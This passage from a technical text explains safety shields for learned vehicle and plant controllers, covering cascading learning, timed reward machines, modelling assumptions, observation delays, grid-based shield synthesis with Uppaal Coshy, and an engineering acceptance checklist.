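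Each car minimises only its own gap. A follower that speeds up and brakes sharply to stay close to the car ahead may make following harder for every car behind it, so the result is not necessarily best for the whole platoon. If every car finds its unique best policy, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning no change can help one car without harming another.

For comparison, they trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for several agents that learn together:

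| Method | Shield | Cost | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random safe choices | yes | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Cars trained one after another, best result | yes | 26,435 | 29 m |
| MAPPO, best policy | no | 16,854 | 19 m |

The best MAPPO policy followed more closely than any shielded one. When Brorholt and colleagues inspected it, they found that its cars risked crashing. Under the braking rule for this model, which requires gaps above 0 m, a follower 19 m behind can safely hold its speed only if it is driving at 8 m/s or less. With the leader used in the experiment, the risk was worth taking on average. Above 10 m/s, the leader was twice as likely to brake as to accelerate, so it seldom drove fast for long. The probability that it would brake continuously from 20 m/s to −10 m/s was about 1 in 6 million.

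Most MAPPO policies did much worse than the best one. Brorholt and colleagues added a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state, and many policies still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mainly because of these penalties. Results also varied widely between training runs. The shielded cars reached similar costs in every run, and reached them much faster.

The difference between 26,435 and 16,854 can't be attributed to the shield alone, because the two methods also differ in their learning algorithm and in whether the cars learn in turn or together, and the study has no unshielded version of cascading learning. The order was reversed in the study's chemical plant, where cascading learning under shields reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy and 292 for a single shielded policy that controlled the whole plant. When a shield splits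 a large learning problem into small ones, this may improve the controller more than the shield's restrictions worsen it.

### Penalties as an alternative

Designers who want to avoid losing performance to a shield can try penalizing safety violations in the reward instead. In the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues, no penalty guaranteed safety. Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rule.

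Raising the penalty further does not reliably make the agents safer. Brorholt and colleagues chose 1,600 for the platoon by starting at 100 and doubling the penalty until safety began to get worse again. The same procedure led to 25,600 for the chemical plant. Very large penalties probably outweigh the rest of the reward, so that a few bad episodes dominate what the agent learns. Each new task also requires trial and error to find the right penalty.

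Penalties worked better when added to a shield than when used in place of one. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, the shield guaranteed safety, and the penalty for corrections only trained the agent to need fewer of them. A badly chosen penalty could therefore reduce performance but not safety.

### Timed reward machines

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer method, timed reward machines, which build time into the reward. They have locations, clocks, guards and resets like a timed automaton, but they only change the reward for an action taken at the wrong time, whereas a timed automaton forbids it. In one example, a simulated taxi has to pick up a passenger within 14 time units and gets a higher reward if it drives slowly on the way.

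The agent chooses a pair $(d,a)$, which means waiting for $d$ time units and then taking action $a$. The action itself takes one time unit. Let $z$ stand for the state of the environment together with the machine's location and clock values. The learning rule is then

$$Q(z,(d,a))\leftarrow Q(z,(d,a))+\alpha\Bigl[R+\gamma^{d+1}\max_{(d',a')}Q(z',(d',a'))-Q(z,(d,a))\Bigr],$$

where $R$ is the reward from the machine and $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction. The exponent $d+1$ makes later rewards count for less after a longer wait.

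If clocks and delays take only whole values, the number of states is finite. Roy and colleagues show that the method then converges to the policy with the highest expected reward, provided the agent tries every choice in every state infinitely often and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. To speed up convergence, the program also works out what each experience would have earned with other clock values and delays, and learns from those results.

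With real-valued clocks, a best policy may not exist. In one small example, the agent has to wait more than 0 but less than 1 time unit before its first move. Waiting exactly 0 or 1 violates the guard and gives a negative total reward, so an agent limited to whole time units cannot earn a positive one. With real-valued delays, waiting 0.1 gives about 11.13, and shorter waits give more, approaching 11.3, so the agent can always do slightly better by waiting slightly less. Open bounds cause the same difficulty for a shield.

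Dividing time into smaller steps gets closer to the best value but soon requires much more computation. For two clocks and a largest constant of 14, as in the taxi example, steps of a tenth give 141 values per clock and almost 20,000 combinations, while steps of a hundredth give almost 2 million combinations. Roy and colleagues therefore use the regions of timed automata and let the agent choose delays very close to whole numbers, where the highest rewards tend to lie.

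An agent that has learned the optimal policy can still miss its deadlines. The penalty for a late pickup is finite, so the optimal policy is to wait whenever the expected gain from waiting exceeds the expected penalty. A shield would forbid waiting as soon as it could make the pickup late, however small the chance.

In return, a timed reward machine needs no model of the environment and can still be used when no shield exists. In the corridor with the second call, where every strategy can miss either the minimum or the deadline, it could penalize each violation and let the agent find the strategy with the lowest penalty. It can also express preferences that a safety rule cannot, such as a penalty for each time unit of waiting. An engineer can put the hard deadlines into a shield and the preferences into the reward, much as David and colleagues did in 2014.

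## Checking that the guarantee holds outside the model

A shield's correctness proof covers every run of the model used to compute the shield. The proof applies to a real vehicle only if the vehicle does nothing that the model rules out. In the two-car game, for example, the whole-number gaps match a continuous simulation at every whole second. But the simulation uses the same acceleration limits as the game, so the match confirms the arithmetic without showing that real cars stay within those limits.

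### What one wrong assumption costs

Suppose Ego, the follower in the two-car game, drives at 20 m/s behind a leader at the same speed, and neither car can reverse. The smallest whole-number gap at which the shield lets Ego hold its speed is 26 m. If the leader immediately brakes to a standstill, Ego stops 6 m behind it, 1 m above the 5 m limit. The table shows how much more of the gap Ego loses if one assumption is wrong. These figures are hand calculations from the equations of motion, not published results.

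| The model assumes | In reality | Further loss of gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ego brakes at 2 m/s² | Ego manages 1.8 m/s² | 11 m |
| Braking starts at full strength | The brakes need 0.5 s to build up | 5 m |
| The leader brakes at 2 m/s² at most | The leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 80 m |
| Sensors are exact | The leader drives at 19 m/s, but the sensor reads 20 | 10 m |
| Decisions come exactly 1 s apart | The next decision comes after 1.2 s | 4 m |
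| The shield computes in no time | Measuring, computing and sending take 0.1 s | 2 m |

Every row in the table breaks the 5 m rule, and a loss of 10 m or more means a crash. An error of 1 m/s in the leader's speed causes ten times the loss that a 1 m error in the measured gap would cause (1 m), because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A program can detect some of these errors by comparing each measurement with the model's predictions. After each of Ego's decisions, the model allows only three next states, one for each acceleration that the leader can choose. If Ego brakes from 20 m/s and is still driving at 18.2 m/s a second later, its brakes are weaker than the model assumes. But the program can check Ego's brakes only when Ego brakes, so engineers also need brake tests on wet roads and with worn tyres. The comparison comes too late if the leader brakes harder than the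 model assumes, because once the leader has slowed by 10 m/s in a second, the gap is already too small.

To be cautious, the model must assume the weakest braking that Ego might manage and the strongest that any leader might. With 2 m/s² for Ego and 10 m/s² for the leader, Ego could hold its speed only at gaps above 105 m. If Ego could brake at 8 m/s² instead, a gap above 30 m would be enough, so most of the 105 m gap comes from the difference in braking between the two cars.

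Recorded driving data can't prove a limit on the leader's braking. Suppose 1,000 independent one-second observations include no braking harder than 2 m/s². A standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency of harder braking still extends to 0.37% of seconds, or about once every four and a half minutes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues face the same problem with their robust shields. They estimate an interval for each transition probability from samples and compute the shield for the worst probabilities in those intervals. Samples alone can't rule out a transition that never occurred in them. They therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

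Their guarantee limits the probability of a violation and holds with a chosen confidence, 95% in the experiments. When samples were scarce, shields built from single best estimates often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it, but in one task none could be built until there were enough samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the measured safety rates are rough. A timed shield doesn't use probabilities. Its proof depends on the list of possible transitions, the part of a model that data alone can't settle.

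The brakes' build-up time is easier to include. The two-car game leaves it out by letting acceleration jump from 2 to −2 m/s² between one decision and the next. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The shield calculates these quantities from past positions. A limit on the $k$-th derivative of position requires a memory of $k$ past states, and they prove that a shorter memory is not always enough.

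In their test model, the environment can also add a disturbance to every commanded movement, so the shield allows for a vehicle that doesn't follow commands exactly. On a grid of about 57,000 positions with four such limits, the fastest of their three methods took 19 seconds. On a slightly larger grid with faster movement, all three exceeded the one-minute time limit.

### Leaving time for the shield to act

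In a last-chance state an output is due at once, so a shield that waits for that state has no time left to compute or send anything. Suppose the light in the light-switch example came on at time 2 and must go off by time 7. If a command takes 0.1 time units to reach the lamp, an *off′* sent at time 7 takes effect at 7.1, which is too late.

Engineers can buy a margin by computing the shield for an earlier deadline. They may have to raise the minimum time as well. If a command takes effect after an unknown delay between 0 and $\delta$, a light that receives *off′* $x$ units after *on′* stays on for anything between $x-\delta$ and $x+\delta$. The shield therefore has to keep to

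$$1+\delta\le x\le5-\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the limits become 1.1 and 4.9, or 11 and 49 in tenths of a unit.

Margins can add up until no shield exists. The corridor light must come on after a call, stay on for at least 4 units and be off within 6 units of the call. If the call also reaches the shield up to $\delta$ late, the shield must send *off′* by $6-2\delta$ on its own clock, and at least $4+\delta$ after *on′*. It must therefore send *on′* by $2-3\delta$, so no shield exists if $\delta$ is greater than two thirds of a unit.

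For the follower at 26 m, the 1 m margin comes only from rounding gaps to whole metres. At 20 m/s, it covers a delay of 0.05 s. A delay of 0.2 s leaves the gap 4 m smaller if Ego was holding 20 m/s, but about 7 m smaller if it was accelerating through 18 m/s, because it also starts braking from a higher speed. Computing the shield for a limit of 13 m instead of 5 m would cover either case.

A cruise-control example shows how much an early boundary helps. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) write the requirement as a hybrid automaton, which resembles a timed automaton but has variables, such as distance and speed, that follow differential equations. The car must stay more than 10 m behind a leader that drives at a constant 50 km/h. It may accelerate only when the gap is above 100 m, and it must slow down when the gap is below 70 m.

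The controller sends one command per second, and the enforcer can insert others in between. In the example run, the enforcer ends the acceleration after 5.22 seconds, at a gap of 99.98 m, and commands the car to slow down after 10.67 seconds, at a gap of 69.99 m. It sends both commands just as the car crosses a boundary.

The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to an event. At the closing speed of about 5.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by less than 3 cm in that time, which is harmless with 60 m left before the limit. However, this is an average from one run on a laptop, and a deadline requires a bound on the slowest response. The method also works only for classes of hybrid automata whose reachable states a program can compute. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and tests on real hardware to future work.

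### When the information is late

A shield that responds immediately can also be wrong if its measurements are old. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, but Ego's information about the leader is one second old. The leader may have been braking for that second, so Ego can hold its speed only if the old reading shows a distance of more than 45 m, rather than 25 m.

Solving an ordinary timed game does not account for late observations, because both players always know the current state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem for games that count time in steps. If information is up to $\delta$ steps late, the shield has an old state and the $\delta$ actions taken since, but no record of what the environment did over those steps. It can allow an action only if that action is safe in every state the environment could have produced.

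Searching all combinations of old states and recent actions takes time that grows exponentially with the delay. The algorithm therefore solves the game first with no delay, then with a delay of one step, then two. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before the next round.

If several replacement actions are safe, the shield can choose the one that leaves the system the most steps from danger, averaged over the states it might now be in. Another rule is to favour states that would stay safe under the longest delay. The two rules usually led to the same action.

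Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested these shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with steps of 0.5 seconds. They made the simulator's standard driving program more reckless and built some caution into the game by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. (For a leader that Ego follows, caution would mean overestimating braking.) In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield received the other car's position late. In the other, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move 1 m per step in any direction, so after a three-step delay a pedestrian could be 3 m from the last observed position.

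Longer delays made the shields brake earlier. The shields also switched on and off more often, because they guarded against dangers that didn't occur. No test ended in a violation. Computing the shield for the crossing took 13 seconds with a delay of one step and 167 seconds with three. For the pedestrians, it took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

The simulated car occasionally reached a state in which the shield had no safe action to offer. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to errors from dividing continuous positions and speeds into steps. The proof no longer applied in those states, although nothing bad happened.

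A second experiment measured what the delay costs. A robot collected treasures in a small grid world while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. These are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, using the rule that moves the robot away from danger:

| Delay in steps | Treasures | Interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
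| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

Three steps of delay reduced the robot's treasures by 37%, so faster sensors may improve performance more than further training of the controller. The method does not yet have a version for real-valued clocks, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest building one with timed games.

### When messages stop arriving

The delay-resilient shields need a known worst-case delay, which a wireless link can't guarantee because a message may never arrive. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) solves this with a timeout. The following car sets its acceleration from the position and speed that the leader broadcasts. If no new message arrives within $T$ seconds, the driver has to take over.

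Let $D$ be the distance between the cars, $v_f$ and $v_l$ the speeds of follower and leader, and $B$ the maximum braking of both. The controller keeps the cars in states where

$$v_f^2\le v_l^2+2BD,$$

which means that if both braked fully at once, they would not collide. Unless the follower would stop before the timeout, its largest safe acceleration $a$ is the solution of

$$v_fT+\frac{aT^2}{2}+\frac{(v_f+aT)^2}{2B}=D+\frac{v_l^2}{2B}.$$

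The left side is the distance the follower needs if it accelerates at $a$ until the timeout and then brakes fully. The right side is the distance from the follower to where the leader would stop if it braked fully from now on.

For example, let both cars drive at 30 m/s, 20 m apart, with $B=10$ m/s². The equation then gives:

| Timeout | Largest safe acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 3.0 m/s² |
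| 1 s | −3.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | −5.9 m/s² |

The follower may speed up if the timeout is half a second, but already has to brake if it is one second, even though nothing has happened yet. A shorter timeout lets the cars drive closer together but requires input from the driver more often.

Loos and colleagues proved with a theorem prover that the cars never collide, and showed separately that accelerating more than their formula allows could cause a collision. The proof covers all real-valued speeds and distances, without restricting them to whole numbers or a grid. Any acceleration between full braking and the formula's limit is also safe, so the formula could serve as a shield for a learned controller. But the proof took 334 manual interactions for a single rule of motion, while a synthesis tool computes a new shield automatically when the model changes.

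The handover to the driver is the weak point. At the timeout, the only manoeuvre the proof guarantees to be safe is immediate full braking, so the driver may take over with no time to react. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs one second to react travels 30 m before braking. Adding the reaction time to $T$ would account for this delay, but in the example the car would then brake instead of accelerating gently.

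### Sampling the true dynamics on a grid

A bouncing ball or an electrical circuit doesn't reduce to whole numbers as neatly as the two-car game. In their 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues built the shields by simulating the system itself:

1. They divide the possible states into equal cells. For the ball, a cell is a small range of heights and speeds.
2. For every cell and every action, they simulate one decision period from several evenly spaced starting points and note which cells the system reaches.
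3. They solve the resulting game by working backwards from the unsafe cells. After each action, the opponent can pick any of the cells noted for it.

The shield is safe if the simulations find every reachable cell, but simulations from a finite number of starting points can miss some. When a quantity is random, such as the speed the ball loses at each bounce, the simulation can use the worst value.

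For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also computed the reachable cells with JuliaReach, a tool that may include too many cells but never leaves one out. Both methods used a grid of 3.6 million cells for the ball:

| Method | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 19 min | no violation in testing |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | no shield found |
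| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

Sampling was about 130 times as fast. Brorholt and colleagues tested the shield on a controller that acts at random, because a trained one might avoid the situations where the shield matters. They report with 99% confidence that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9999%, but the million runs they describe support only 99.9995%, the figure the paper gives for its other tasks. If $N$ runs contain no violation, the probability of a violation could still be about $5/N$ at that confidence, so reaching 99.9999% would take about five million runs.

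Such tests can fail to reveal transitions that the sampling missed. On a coarse grid for a voltage converter, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield, and testing found no violation. With three or four points on the same grid, the method concluded that no shield exists, so two points had missed some transitions. Those transitions may rule out a shield only because the coarse cells exaggerate the danger, or they may cause violations too rarely for random actions to expose them. A hostile controller would be a harder test, since it could steer towards the missed transitions. For the ball, sampling two points on a coarser grid did lead to an unsafe run.

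For cruise control, a grid of 190,000 cells was too coarse to yield a shield. With 1.5 million cells, synthesis took 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of starting points, and testing supported 99.9995% safety. Sampling needs only a simulator, whereas earlier work on this car required a carefully designed safety strategy.

### Uppaal Coshy

In 2023, the researchers still had to adapt the sampling to each model by hand. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates this step within Uppaal. The user supplies a model, a safety rule, and the range and number of cells for each variable. The tool then computes a shield, which Uppaal Stratego can use while training a controller.

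The two-car game assumes, among other things, that decisions come at fixed intervals. This assumption is no longer necessary, at least if the designer knows the range of possible intervals. In one example, the time between decisions varies at random between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, and the tool computes a slightly different shield.

Automation also weakens the guarantee against random effects, because the tool samples random outcomes instead of looking for the worst one. It repeats each simulation as many times as the user specifies, up to 20 in the published tests, so it can miss a rare bad outcome. If the user leaves a variable out of the grid, every simulation starts with that variable at its initial value, even if it would really have a different value at that point. Brorholt and colleagues warn that carelessly omitting a variable can make the shield unsafe.

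The user also has to decide how the tool treats states outside the grid. For the ball, the grid covers heights up to 11 m and speeds up to 13 m/s, but a hard hit can take the ball beyond that. By default, the tool stops with an error. It can also count leaving the grid as unsafe, and the shield then forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. If the user treats everything outside the grid as safe, the shield permits more actions, but the calculation no longer covers a ball that leaves the grid and comes back.

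A separate program compresses the finished shield by merging neighbouring cells with the same safe actions into larger boxes. This shrank the ball's table from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes in 53 seconds, and a voltage converter's from 136,800 cells to 571 boxes. The compression does not change the shield's behaviour, unlike methods that save space by giving up some safe actions.

The guarantee remains statistical. Brorholt and colleagues found no violation in 10,000 runs of each shield and state that the shields are at least 99.47% safe. That figure is probably missing a digit, because 10,000 runs without a violation support a lower bound of about 99.95%, which also matches the tool's output for the ball. Even the higher figure allows one violation in 2,000 runs, which is far too many for a car.

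### An acceptance checklist

Before a timed shield goes into service, engineers should be able to confirm each of these points:

1. Every limit in the model has a source. For the vehicle itself, this means measurements under the worst conditions in which it will operate. For other road users, it means a reason why they can't exceed the limit, because recordings alone don't provide one.
2. The margin in the model's deadlines exceeds the longest delay between a measurement and its effect on the vehicle. Engineers measure this delay on the final hardware under full load, and the average doesn't count.
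3. The shield has passed tests with a random controller and with a hostile one. The hostile controller always picks the action that brings the vehicle closest to the edge of the winning region, while the simulated leader brakes at the worst moment. For a claimed violation probability of $p$ per run, the tests include at least $5/p$ runs without a violation.
4. The same tests fail when they should. If engineers weaken the simulated brakes from 2 to 1.8 m/s² and still find no violation, the tests never reached the states in which the shield matters.
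5. The system logs every intervention, with the state, the proposed action, the executed action and the state one decision later. Engineers compare that last state with the model's predictions. They also investigate a rising intervention rate, which may mean that the controller or the traffic has changed, and a rate of zero, which may mean that the shield isn't connected.
6. The shield has a defined response outside the winning region, where the computed strategy offers no safe action. Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead of Ego at 14 m/s while Ego is driving at 20 m/s. Even with immediate braking, Ego would need a gap of more than 56 m. The program should then brake fully, raise an alarm and return to the computed strategy only once the measured state is back inside the region.
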